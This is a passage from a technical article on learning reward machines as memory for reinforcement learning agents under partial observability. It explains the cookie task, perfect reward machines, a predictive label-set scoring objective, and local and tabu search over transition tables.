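# Local search for reward machines as memory under partial observability

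## Memory, hidden state and reward machines

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that describes a task in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The automaton reads a stream of named events (the agent pressed a button, the agent entered the blue room), changes state on some of them, and outputs a reward at every step. At first, people wrote these machines by hand and gave them to the agent to specify its task. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) proposed also using the automaton's current state as memory when the agent cannot see everything that matters. They showed that a program can find a suitable automaton from recorded experience by tabu search, a heuristic that changes a candidate machine one transition at a time.

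Other groups infer reward machines with exact solvers, programs that can prove that no better machine exists. The value of that proof depends on how "better" is defined. As a very small example can show, a machine can reproduce rewards as well as possible and still be useless as a memory.

### The cookie task

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), which extends the 2019 paper, uses the example of a grid world with three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue room. The agent eats the cookie by reaching it, earns a reward of 1, and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. Each episode starts without a cookie and lasts 5,000 steps, so the agent's task is to repeat this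 loop as many times as possible.

The agent sees only the room or hallway it is in. Consider the hallway square just outside the orange room. An agent that has just eaten a cookie should cross that square into the room to press the button, and an agent that has just pressed the button should cross it on the way out. The observation at that square is the same in both cases, so a policy without memory, which chooses its action from the current observation alone, has to treat them alike. If it always turns in, the agent never gets away from the button, and if it always turns away, the agent never reaches it. A policy that chooses randomly at that square will eventually eat some cookies, but slowly. The same problem occurs further along the hallway, where an agent that has just found the blue room empty should head for the green one, but its current observation doesn't show that it has already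 checked the blue room.

### Hidden state and belief

Such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Toro Icarte and colleagues write as a tuple $\langle S, O, A, r, p, \omega, \gamma, \mu \rangle$. $S$ is the set of environment states; in the cookie task, a state is the agent's position and the cookie's location. The distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. At every step the agent takes an action $a$ from the set $A$, the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward according to $r$. The agent also receives an observation $o$ from the set $O$, with probability $\omega(o \mid s')$, but never $s'$ itself. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

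"Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present. Environment states are Markov by definition, but observations often aren't, as in the hallway, and the best action may then depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Histories grow without limit, so an agent needs a summary of them.

If the agent has the full model, meaning $p$ and $\omega$, there is a standard summary called the belief state: a probability $b_t(s)$ for each environment state, given everything seen so far. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$ the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

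$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; \omega(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s \in S} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, and the factor in front weights each candidate state by the probability of the new observation in that state. In the cookie task, pressing the button splits the belief evenly between "cookie in green" and "cookie in blue". If the agent then walks into the blue room and sees no cookie, all the belief moves to green, because that observation has probability zero if the cookie is in blue. The agent can see its own position, so it is uncertain only about the cookie, and only four beliefs can arise: there is no cookie, it is equally likely to be in green or blue, it is in green, or it is in blue.

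A policy that acts optimally on the belief state is optimal for the POMDP. But a learning agent does not initially know $p$ and $\omega$, so it cannot compute the belief update.

### Labels and the reward machine

A reward machine can do the same bookkeeping without those probabilities if a labelling function $L$ identifies the relevant events. This function takes one step of raw experience (the observation before, the action, and the observation after) and returns a label, the set of properties that hold at that step. Toro Icarte and colleagues use seven properties for the cookie task: one for each room, one for the hallway, and one each for "a cookie is in view", "the agent just pressed the button" and "the agent just ate a cookie". Seven properties allow 128 labels, but only about nine can occur in this task.

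The method takes the labelling function as given, which is a substantial assumption because someone has to decide that buttons and cookies matter and build detectors for them. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call this reliance a critical bottleneck and infer the labels along with the machine. However, they work from an agent's policy in a fully observable environment, which is a different problem from the one here.

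Given a set $\mathcal{P}$ of properties, a reward machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one in which every episode begins.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U$ gives the next machine state for each pair of machine state and label.
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward for the same pair.

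Programmers may find it easier to think of a reward machine as a function with one global variable. Toro Icarte and colleagues' slides for the 2019 paper describe it this way, using a task in which an agent must visit places A, B, C and D in order. The machine state is the value of a variable `m`, which starts at 0, goes up by one when the agent reaches the next place on the list, and resets to 0 at D, where the function outputs a reward of 1.

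Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) keeps the tuple above, while *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) attaches rewards to pairs of machine states and adds an accepting and a rejecting state. These differences matter mainly in the search for the smallest machine that fits some data, because the answer depends on which inputs can determine the reward.

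Toro Icarte and colleagues give a machine for the cookie task with four states, one for each belief. In $u_0$ there is no cookie, in $u_1$ there is a cookie in one of the two rooms, in $u_2$ it is in the green room, and in $u_3$ it is in the blue room. Pressing the button leads to $u_1$, looking into either room then leads to $u_2$ or $u_3$, and eating the cookie leads back to $u_0$.

| What happens | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
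|---|---|---|---|
| The episode starts in the hallway | hallway | $u_0$ | – |
| The agent enters the orange room | orange | $u_0$ | 0 |
| It presses the button | orange, button pressed | $u_1$ | 0 |
| It returns to the hallway | hallway | $u_1$ | 0 |
| It enters the blue room and finds nothing | blue | $u_2$ | 0 |
| It returns to the hallway | hallway | $u_2$ | 0 |
| It enters the green room and sees the cookie | green, cookie in view | $u_2$ | 0 |
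| It reaches the cookie | green, cookie eaten | $u_0$ | 1 |

The hallway appears three times with the same label but a different machine state each time. In $u_0$ the agent should go to the orange room, in $u_1$ it should try the green or the blue room, and in $u_2$ it should go to the green room. In the fifth row, the agent has not yet seen the cookie, but the machine state already encodes where it is.

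To use the machine as memory, the agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid o, u)$ that takes the current observation $o$ and machine state $u$. After each action, the labelling function produces a label, which $\delta_u$ uses to update $u$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can treat the pair $(o, u)$ as a fully visible state. This is correct for the four-state machine because the cookie task is Markov over these pairs, though not over observations alone. The agent has only at most four times as many situations to learn about. The usual alternative is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from step to step and learns during training what to keep in it.

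### What makes a machine good

All this assumes that the agent already has the right reward machine. An agent that starts with only traces, the recordings of its own episodes, needs a criterion for choosing between machines, and the literature contains two main ones.

One criterion for a learned machine is that it reproduces the observed rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) looks for the minimal consistent machine, the one with the fewest states that reproduces every reward sequence in the sample. In that paper's setting, the agent sees the full environment state and only the reward depends on the past, so a machine that accounts for the rewards holds all the memory the agent needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) likewise describes the machine as enough memory to make a history-dependent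 reward Markov. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* treats each machine state as a measure of how far the agent has advanced towards its goal.

Under partial observability the criterion can fail completely. In the cookie task, the reward is 1 when the property "the agent just ate a cookie" holds and 0 otherwise, so a machine with a single state reproduces it perfectly. No machine is smaller, so an exact solver would return this one with a proof of optimality, even though it would not help the agent in the hallway.

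The failure can occur even when the reward isn't written into a label. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, construct a task in which an agent must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. It earns a reward only if it sits down after reaching the toilet. Two machine states, "has reached the toilet" and "has not", are enough to account for every reward. Neither records whether the agent has the key, which determines whether it can move up from the corridor. Wu and colleagues distinguish reward dependencies, where the reward depends on the past, from transition dependencies, where the next observation does. The minimal reward machine captures only reward dependencies.

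In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) show that their algorithm recovers a target machine when it can act to answer its own queries. Learning from rewards, it recovered the four-state cookie machine in all ten trials, at about a second per trial. But Rens and Raskin had installed that machine as the reward function to be found. They had also changed the labels to report crumbs in a room instead of the act of eating. The experiment is therefore no evidence that rewards alone would lead a learner to the right memory in the original task.

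Toro Icarte and colleagues adopt the other criterion, prediction. Suppose the agent steps from the hallway into the green room. With the one-state machine, two labels are always possible, green with a cookie in view and green without. With the four-state machine, both remain possible only in $u_1$; in $u_2$ there must be a cookie, and in $u_0$ and $u_3$ there cannot be one. Their objective favors machines that narrow the possible labels in this way, and does not measure how well the machine reproduces rewards.

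One could also rank machines by the reward an agent can earn with them, since the purpose of the memory is to increase that reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider this but decide against it because it would require computing an optimal policy for every candidate.

### How to search for it

Whichever criterion one picks, one must still find a machine that does well on it, and the number of candidates is enormous. With four machine states and nine labels, the transition table has 36 entries, each with four possible values, which gives about $5 \times 10^{21}$ tables. With ten states, the limit that Toro Icarte and colleagues set in their reinforcement learning experiments, the same nine labels give $10^{90}$. Many of these tables differ only in the names of their states, but removing the duplicates still leaves an enormous number.

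An exact solver searches such a space systematically, discards regions that cannot contain a better solution and, given enough time, proves that its answer is optimal. The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Xu and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They describe SAT-based inference, which uses a logic solver to check this for increasing values of $k$, and add that it does not scale to large problems.

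Heuristic methods find an answer sooner but do not prove that it is optimal. Tabu search and local search with restarts are heuristics. Wu and colleagues' state-merging method is also a heuristic, but it can guarantee minimality under certain conditions. It starts from a tree of all recorded traces and merges states that do not contradict each other. It runs in polynomial time and is guaranteed to return the smallest correct machine only if the traces are rich enough to rule out every wrong merger.

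The criterion and the search method are separate choices, and published methods occupy all four combinations.

| | Exact solver | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict which labels can come next** | Mixed integer linear programming and constraint programming, in the 2021 study by Toro Icarte and colleagues | Tabu search, in the 2019 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues; local search with restarts, in their 2021 study |
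| **Reproduce the rewards with few states** | SAT-based inference, in Xu and colleagues | Polynomial-time heuristics, in Xu and colleagues; state merging, in Wu and colleagues |

Tabu search on the predictive objective and SAT-based inference of the minimal consistent machine differ in both criterion and search method. If one gives an agent a better memory than the other, the cause may be the criterion, the search method or both. In the cookie task the cause is the criterion, since an exact solver and a heuristic could both easily find the one-state machine. Isolating the effect of the search method requires keeping the criterion fixed, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did in 2021 when they ran two exact solvers and two local searches on the same predictive objective.

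## Choosing the machine that best predicts the next event

In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues argued for ranking machines by their predictions. Their extended 2021 study keeps the argument and most of the mathematics, and they published its journal version in 2023.

### Three machines for the cookie task

The argument starts from three machines for the cookie task. All output 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise, so they differ only in what they remember.

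The smallest machine that fits the rewards has one state and remembers nothing. The agent needs a memory, so Toro Icarte and colleagues reject the goal of finding the smallest machine that fits, which is common in research on learning an unknown automaton from examples of its inputs and outputs.

The three-state machine starts in $u_0$, which means there is no cookie, and moves to $u_1$ when the agent presses the button. If the agent then finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to $u_2$, which means the cookie must be in the green room. With this machine, the agent can go to the button in $u_0$, go to the blue room in $u_1$ and eat the cookie if there is one, and go to the green room in $u_2$. This policy is optimal for the task, so no machine would rank above this one if machines were ranked by the reward their best policy earns.

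Toro Icarte and colleagues consider that a desirable property and reject the criterion only because it requires too much computation. A machine with ten states and nine labels has 90 transitions, each of which could lead to nine other states, so 810 neighboring machines differ from it in a single transition. A local search would have to solve 810 reinforcement learning problems before making its first move. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave finding a less computationally demanding method to future work.

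The four-state machine adds a state for "the cookie is in the blue room". An agent that always checks the blue room first doesn't need this state, because if the cookie is there, the agent eats it immediately. But an agent that checks the green room first, or leaves the blue room without eating the cookie, needs the state to predict what it will find next. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the current observation is enough to predict everything in this task except what the agent will see on entering a room. Four states are enough to predict that as well as possible.

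| Machine | Reproduces the rewards | Supports an optimal policy | Predicts as well as the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | yes | no | no |
| Three states | yes | yes | no |
| Four states | yes | yes | yes |

Prediction is easier to measure than the value of a policy because a candidate machine can be run over the recorded traces and its predictions compared with what came next. Prediction also uses more of the data. An agent that moves at random eats few cookies, but whenever it enters a room, the trace records whether a cookie was there.

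### The perfect reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect for a task, with respect to a labelling function $L$, if the following holds for every trace that any policy could generate:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, x_t, a_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for action $a_t$, and $x_t$ is the machine state at time $t$. The machine starts in $u_0$, and $\delta_u$ updates its state with the label of each step, so $x_t$ already reflects the label that came with $o_t$. The left side is the best prediction of the next observation and reward from the whole history. The right side uses only the current observation, machine state and action. If the two always agree, the machine state holds everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the next observation and reward.

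The three-state machine fails the definition because of the words "any policy". Suppose the agent presses the button, finds the green room empty and returns to the hallway. The cookie must now be in the blue room, but the machine has no state for this and is still in $u_1$, as it would be if the agent had not checked either room. The chance of finding the cookie in the blue room would then be one half. The same observation, machine state and action can therefore lead to the cookie with probability one or one half, depending on the history. This problem doesn't arise if the agent always checks the blue room first, but the definition also covers policies that check the green room first.

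The definition places no condition on $\delta_r$, the rewards that the machine itself outputs. Only its states and transitions matter.

### When a perfect machine exists

Theorem 4 in the 2021 study shows that such a machine exists if only finitely many belief states are reachable from the start of the task. The proof constructs the machine using one state for each reachable belief state and one property for each pair of action and observation, so the labels identify exactly what the agent did and saw. Bayes' rule turns an old belief, an action and a new observation into exactly one new belief, so each transition of the machine can match one belief update. Because the belief state determines the probability of every next observation and reward, the machine predicts them as well as the whole history does. The four-state cookie machine follows the same pattern.

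This construction defines its own labels. In 2019 Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore promised a perfect machine only "with respect to some labelling function", a qualification that the 2021 wording of the theorem omits. The qualification matters in practice because the agent is given its labelling function. Suppose the one for the cookie task had no property for pressing the button. A visit to the orange room would then produce the same labels whether or not the agent pressed the button, and no machine reading those labels could distinguish the two cases, however many states it had.

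The condition on belief states is restrictive too. Suppose the agent's camera missed a cookie one time in ten, independently at each look. After pressing the button, the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the cookie being in the blue room. If it looks in and sees nothing, Bayes' rule lowers this to 1/11. Further empty looks lower it to 1/101, then 1/1001, and so on, without ever reaching zero. Each of these beliefs implies a different chance of seeing the cookie at the next look. A finite machine cannot distinguish infinitely many beliefs, so no perfect machine exists for this version of the task. A small machine might still be good enough, since the beliefs soon become almost identical.

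### Why its policies are optimal

Theorem 5 states that, with a perfect machine, any policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the original task. The proof uses a 1994 result by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman that an optimal policy over belief states is optimal for the POMDP. A perfect machine predicts observations and rewards exactly as the belief states do, so it models the same decision problem and has the same optimal policies.

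One can also see this by writing out the value of an action, meaning the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(o,u,a) = \sum_{o',\,r} \Pr(o', r \mid o, u, a)\,\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(o', u', a') \Big], \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(o,a,o'))$$

Because the machine is perfect, the probabilities in the sum depend on the past only through $o$ and $u$. The labelling function and the transition table then determine the next machine state $u'$, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. So if two histories end in the same observation and machine state, every plan has the same value after both, and the agent gains nothing by telling them apart. For instance, when the agent is in the hallway and the machine is in $u_1$, it doesn't matter whether the agent pressed the button five steps ago or fifty.

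*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adopts the definition and both theorems, ranks this guarantee well above the one about existence. That seems right, since existence alone doesn't help an agent. But the converse of the guarantee is false, because the three-state cookie machine supports an optimal policy without being perfect. Perfect prediction can therefore require extra states. It adds one in the cookie task, and could add many more in a task full of details that are predictable but don't affect the reward.

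### From probabilities to sets of labels

The direct way to find a perfect machine would be to fit a model of $\Pr(o', r \mid o, u, a)$ for each candidate and keep the candidate whose model predicts best. Toro Icarte and colleagues decide against this because it can take a lot of computation, especially when the observations are images. Instead, they predict labels rather than observations, and consider only which labels can come next, not how likely each is. A perfect machine must be able to tell which labels can come next, so they are testing a necessary condition for perfection.

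To score a candidate, one first reduces every trace $i$ to its labels $\sigma_{i,0}, \sigma_{i,1}, \ldots$ and runs the machine over them, which gives a machine state $x_{i,t}$ for every step. For each pair of machine state $u$ and label $\sigma$, one then collects the set $N(u,\sigma)$ of all labels that came next at least once when the machine was in $u$ and the current label was $\sigma$. The score adds up the logarithms of the sizes of these sets, over every step of every trace:

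$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i \sum_t \ln \big| N(x_{i,t}, \sigma_{i,t}) \big| \qquad \text{subject to} \quad |U| \le u_{\max}$$

The logarithm comes from treating the machine as a forecaster. Suppose one has to assign probabilities to the next label and knows only which labels are possible. The simplest choice is to spread the probability evenly, so that each label in the set gets $1/|N(x_{i,t}, \sigma_{i,t})|$. The likelihood of the recorded data, meaning the probability that these forecasts give to everything that actually followed, is the product over all steps:

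$$\prod_i \prod_t \frac{1}{\big|N(x_{i,t}, \sigma_{i,t})\big|}$$

The sum above is the negative logarithm of this product, so the machine with the lowest score makes the data most likely under a uniform guess. A step with only one possible next label adds $\ln 1 = 0$. Dividing the score by the number of steps and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the number of possible next labels per step under that machine.

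The sets ignore frequency, so a label that came next once counts as much as one that came next a thousand times. The score also never penalizes extra states, because splitting a machine state in two gives each half a subset of the old set of next labels, so no term in the sum can grow. Only the limit $u_{\max}$, which the user has to choose, keeps the machine small. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that, with unlimited data from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within this limit reaches the lowest possible score, though an imperfect machine may reach it too.

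### A worked example

Suppose the agent leaves the hallway and enters a room 100 times in the traces from the cookie task. Without memory, five labels are possible each time: orange, green with a cookie in view, green without one, blue with a cookie in view, and blue without one.

Suppose that 40 of the exits occur after the agent presses the button but before it looks into either room. All five labels are then possible. The other 60 occur when the history determines whether there is a cookie and, if so, where. The agent can still choose among three rooms, but each room can be in only one condition, so three labels are possible. Suppose also that every possible label comes up at least once.

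The one-state machine puts all 100 exits together and leaves five options each time, for a score of $100 \ln 5 = 160.9$. The four-state machine leaves five options in $u_1$ and three in each of its other states, for a score of $40 \ln 5 + 60 \ln 3 = 130.3$.

Scoring the three-state machine requires a breakdown of the 60 settled exits. Suppose 20 occur when there is no cookie, 10 after the agent has found the blue room empty, and 30 after it has found the green room empty or has seen a cookie and walked away from it. The three-state machine narrows the options for the first two groups, which total 30 exits. It is still in $u_1$ for the other 30, as it is for the 40 exits that really are uncertain.

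| Machine | Exits with five options | Exits with three options | Score | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 100 | 0 | 160.9 | 5.0 |
| Three states | 70 | 30 | 145.6 | 4.3 |
| Four states | 40 | 60 | 130.3 | 3.7 |

Because the score is a logarithm, the gap of 30.6 between the one-state and four-state machines means that, under the uniform guess, the four-state machine makes the same 100 exits about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times as likely. The three-state machine scores between them, although an agent could earn as much reward with it as with the four-state machine. The score measures how well a machine's memory predicts coming events, including events that an optimal agent would never need to predict.

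### Filling in the rewards

Rewards play no part in this score, so the search leaves $\delta_r$ open. Once it has settled on the states and transitions, Toro Icarte and colleagues fill in the rewards by averaging. They go through the traces, find every step on which the machine was in state $u$ and read label $\sigma$, and compute

$$\delta_r(u,\sigma) = \frac{\text{sum of the rewards on those steps}}{\text{number of those steps} + \epsilon}$$

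where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero when a pair never occurs. In the cookie task, if the agent ate a cookie in the green room 50 times while the machine was in $u_2$, the rewards add up to 50 and the average is just under 1. If only half of those steps had earned a reward, the machine would output about 0.5 every time.

An agent can learn its policy from the environment's rewards without these averages. It needs them if it uses one experience to update the policies of several machine states, because it then has to work out what reward the same step would have earned in a different state.

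If the machine's memory lacks something relevant to the reward, two histories can lead to the same machine state and label but to different rewards. The machine then outputs an average of the two, which does not recover the missing information. Adding a property for the reward to the label could guard against this, because the score would then also favor machines that predict the reward. This would be consistent with the theory, since Toro Icarte and colleagues note that one can always treat the reward as part of the observation.

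### Earlier work on predictive memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues credit much of their approach to predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2002. In that framework, a test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The idea is to find a set of core tests whose probabilities determine the probability of every other test. The agent can then use the core tests' probabilities as its state, without modeling what is hidden.

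In the cookie task, the tests "go to the green room and see a cookie" and "go to the blue room and see a cookie" are enough to keep track of the cookie. Their probabilities are (0, 0) when there is no cookie, (1/2, 1/2) after the agent presses the button, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) once the agent has looked into a room. These four pairs correspond to the four states of the perfect machine. The score based on sets of labels uses only whether each probability is zero.

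Toro Icarte and colleagues also cite the deterministic Markov models from Mahmud's *Constructing States for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Such a model is a finite automaton that reads action-observation pairs and serves as the agent's memory. For each automaton state and action, it has a probability distribution over the next reward and another over the next automaton state. Mahmud also proved a counterpart to Theorem 5: if these distributions are correct for every history, an optimal policy over the automaton's states is optimal for the environment.

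Toro Icarte and colleagues list these models among those that predict the next observation, but Mahmud deliberately left observations out of the prediction. He argued that someone crossing a street needs to model the cars but not the swaying of the trees. His criterion still differs from finding the smallest reward machine that fits the rewards. In the cookie task, a reward machine reads the label "the agent just ate a cookie" before it outputs the reward, so one state is enough. Mahmud's automaton has to predict the reward from its state and the action alone, before the next observation arrives. A single state would fail at this, because the reward for a step depends on whether a cookie is next to the agent.

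Mahmud also found his automata by stochastic search, nine years before Toro Icarte and colleagues applied tabu search to reward machines. His program starts with one state and repeatedly proposes a random change. With probability 0.6 it adds a new state at the edge of the automaton, and with probability 0.4 it redirects a transition back to an earlier state. It then computes the ratio of the new automaton's probability to the old one's, given the recorded rewards. If the ratio is more than 25, the program always accepts the new automaton. Otherwise it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio divided by 25. The program can therefore accept a worse automaton, which helps it escape local optima.

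Mahmud tested this against Utile Suffix Memory, an older method that remembers a variable number of recent steps. On three mazes, the agents with automata were slower at first but eventually reached the goal about as fast. Their automata had 45, 68 and 91 states on average, compared with 205, 232 and 624 for the older method. The search took about five minutes, while Utile Suffix Memory took tens of seconds. The automata earned far more reward on three farming tasks in which the agent had to keep count of how far each of several crops had grown. No fixed number of recent steps is enough to do that.

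Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the general problem as a search for a map from histories to states. He scores a map by adding the bits needed to encode the resulting sequence of states, the bits needed to encode the rewards given those states, and a penalty for the map's complexity. In his example, each observation is a coin flip, and the reward depends on the last two flips. For 1,000 steps, his formulas give a total of about 2,015 bits if the agent remembers no flips, 2,036 if it remembers one, and 1,096 if it remembers two. Because remembering one flip scores worse than remembering none, a search that extended the memory one flip at a time and accepted only improvements would never reach the two-flip memory.

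Hutter therefore proposed a stochastic search that splits or merges states at random and accepts a change that adds $c$ bits with probability $2^{-c}$. He worked out the algorithm only for context trees, in which each state represents a specific sequence of recent observations. The earlier paper *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) had listed smart stochastic search as one of the major open problems.

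Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, ran the first experiments with this framework. They mention finite automata as a more general class of maps but search only context trees. Their agent first acts at random, then searches for a good map, learns a policy on the resulting states, and repeats the search with the new data. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent also starts by exploring at random and searches again when new data cast doubt on its machine. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, extended the approach to trees with loops, which can retain information over long delays. On TMaze, a task that requires long memory, their method outperformed those based on LSTMs, a common type of recurrent neural network.

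In practice, Hutter's score is closer to the predictive objective than its emphasis on rewards suggests. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* explains that maps such as suffix trees always turn different observation sequences into different state sequences. Encoding the states then amounts to encoding the observations, and the score becomes the likelihood of the observations with a complexity penalty. The remaining difference is that Hutter estimates how often each outcome occurs and penalizes every additional parameter, while Toro Icarte and colleagues count the possible labels and cap the number of states.

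So before 2019, researchers had already searched heuristically for automata to use as memory and scored memories by their predictions. Toro Icarte and colleagues' main change was to have the automaton read labels instead of raw observations. This keeps the transition table small even when the observations are images, which the neural network that learns the policy processes instead.

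## Local search with restarts and tabu search

There are far too many machines to score them all with the predictive objective, so Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a random machine and improve it one transition at a time. Their two versions of this search, local search with restarts and tabu search, differ in what happens when no single change improves the score. Both have to run every candidate machine over the recorded traces, so shortening the traces first saves computation.

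### Compressing the traces

An agent needs several steps to cross a room or the hallway, so its traces contain long runs of the same label. An episode of the cookie task might begin with four steps in the hallway, three in the orange room, one press of the button, seven steps in the hallway, two in the empty blue room, eight in the hallway, and one in the green room with a cookie in view. Compression replaces each run with a single label, which reduces these 26 steps to seven labels. In the three tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested, it reduced a million steps to between about 26,000 and 49,000 labels on average.

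Compression is optional, and it assumes that seeing the same label again immediately tells the agent nothing new about the hidden state. That seems safe in the hallway, where it makes no difference whether the agent spent four steps or eight. It would be wrong if the button produced a cookie only when the agent pressed it twice in a row, because one press and two presses would leave the same compressed trace. It would also be wrong if a cookie disappeared after twenty steps, because compression removes information about how much time has passed. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that in such cases compression may still help the search find good machines sooner, but the search will not find optimal ones.

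Compression also changes the weights in the score. Eight consecutive steps in the hallway contribute eight terms to the sum before compression and one term after it, so the score no longer depends on how long the agent stays there.

A further problem is that the search sees compressed traces, while the agent later feeds the machine one label per step. Suppose a machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on the label "hallway", and from $u_1$ back to $u_0$ on the same label. On compressed traces, it switches once per visit to the hallway. In use, it would switch at every step, and its state after the visit would depend on whether the agent took an odd or even number of steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues rule out such machines with a constraint:

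$$\delta_u(u',\sigma) = u \;\Rightarrow\; \delta_u(u,\sigma) = u \qquad \text{for all } u, u' \in U \text{ and every label } \sigma$$

Under this constraint, if a label leads into a state, the same label must then keep the machine in that state. The machine can change state only on the first label of a run, so a run of any length has the same effect as a single label. This also means that no machine can count repeated labels, so the agent's memory would fail in the task with two presses, even though the labels it receives in use are not compressed.

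Toro Icarte and colleagues always keep an episode's first label and compress only from the second one onwards. This is because every machine is in $u_0$ when the first label arrives, and $\delta_u$ is first applied to the second label. If an episode starts with four hallway steps, the machine's first input in use is therefore "hallway". If compression reduced those four steps to one, its first input during the search would be "orange", so a machine that leaves $u_0$ on "hallway" would behave differently in the search than in use. With the first label kept, the example above becomes hallway, hallway, orange, and so on, with eight labels instead of seven.

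### Merging traces into a prefix tree

Reward machines are deterministic, so two traces that begin with the same labels must take a machine through the same states until they diverge. A prefix tree stores each shared beginning only once. Take four short traces from the cookie task, already compressed:

1. hallway, hallway, orange, button pressed, hallway, blue, hallway, green with cookie
2. hallway, hallway, orange, button pressed, hallway, green, hallway
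3. hallway, hallway, orange, hallway, blue
4. hallway, hallway, blue, hallway

They contain 24 labels, but the tree needs only 14 nodes. The number at each node is the count of traces that continue beyond it:

```
hallway (4)
└─ hallway (4)
   ├─ orange (3)
   │  ├─ button pressed (2)
   │  │  └─ hallway (2)
   │  │     ├─ blue (1)
   │  │     │  └─ hallway (1)
   │  │     │     └─ green with cookie (0)
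   │  │     └─ green (1)
   │  │        └─ hallway (0)
   │  └─ hallway (1)
   │     └─ blue (0)
   └─ blue (1)
      └─ hallway (0)
```

To build the tree, a program follows each trace from the root, adds one to the count of every node it leaves, and creates a new branch when the next label has none. To score a machine, it assigns a machine state $x_n$ to every node $n$ and computes

$$\sum_n w_n \ln \big| N(x_n, \sigma_n) \big|$$

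where $\sigma_n$ is the node's label and $w_n$ its count. The result equals the sum over all the separate traces. A node where every trace ends has a count of zero because there is no next label to predict.

How much the tree saves depends on how long the episodes are. In the cookie task, a million steps make 200 episodes, with about 240 labels each after compression. If the agent can choose from three rooms each time it leaves the hallway, five exits allow 243 routes, so most of the 200 traces will have diverged after roughly ten labels. The tree should therefore save only a few percent there, and more when there are many short episodes.

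### One step of the search

The search starts from a machine drawn uniformly at random from those with at most $u_{\max}$ states. Its neighbors are the machines that differ from it in exactly one transition. The program scores every neighbor on the traces, moves to the one with the lowest score, and repeats.

For a full transition table with $|U|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ labels, the sizes are as follows:

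| Quantity | Formula | 10 states, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | $\lvert U\rvert \cdot \lvert\Sigma\rvert$ | 200 |
| Neighbors to score at each step | $\lvert U\rvert \cdot \lvert\Sigma\rvert \cdot (\lvert U\rvert - 1)$ | 1,800 |
| Possible tables | $\lvert U\rvert^{\lvert U\rvert \cdot \lvert\Sigma\rvert}$ | $10^{200}$ |

A run of 100 steps scores at most 180,000 machines, a negligible share of $10^{200}$. The search can succeed only if good machines tend to have good neighbors, so that the scores guide it toward better ones.

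The self-loop constraint shrinks the search space. For a single label, the table specifies the next state for each of the ten states, which allows $10^{10}$ combinations. Under the constraint, any state the label leads to must loop to itself on that label, and only 2,237,921 combinations satisfy this. With 20 labels, that leaves about $10^{127}$ tables. The constraint also blocks some single changes. For example, if "hallway" leads from $u_1$ to $u_2$, the search cannot remove the hallway loop at $u_2$ until it has redirected the transition from $u_1$.

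### A descent that gets stuck

The cookie task shows how this works and how it can fail. Take the 100 hallway exits used earlier to compare machines, and suppose the search happens to start from a ten-state machine in which every transition loops back to its own state. This machine never leaves $u_0$, so it has no memory. Of the 20 exits when there is no cookie, suppose 4 come before the agent first presses the button, 8 after it eats a cookie in the green room, and 8 after it eats one in the blue room.

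| Transition changed | Exits with five options | Exits with three options | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting machine) | 100 | 0 | 160.9 |
| Pressing the button leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$ | 96 | 4 | 158.9 |
| Eating in the green room leads from $u_1$ to $u_0$ | 88 | 12 | 154.8 |
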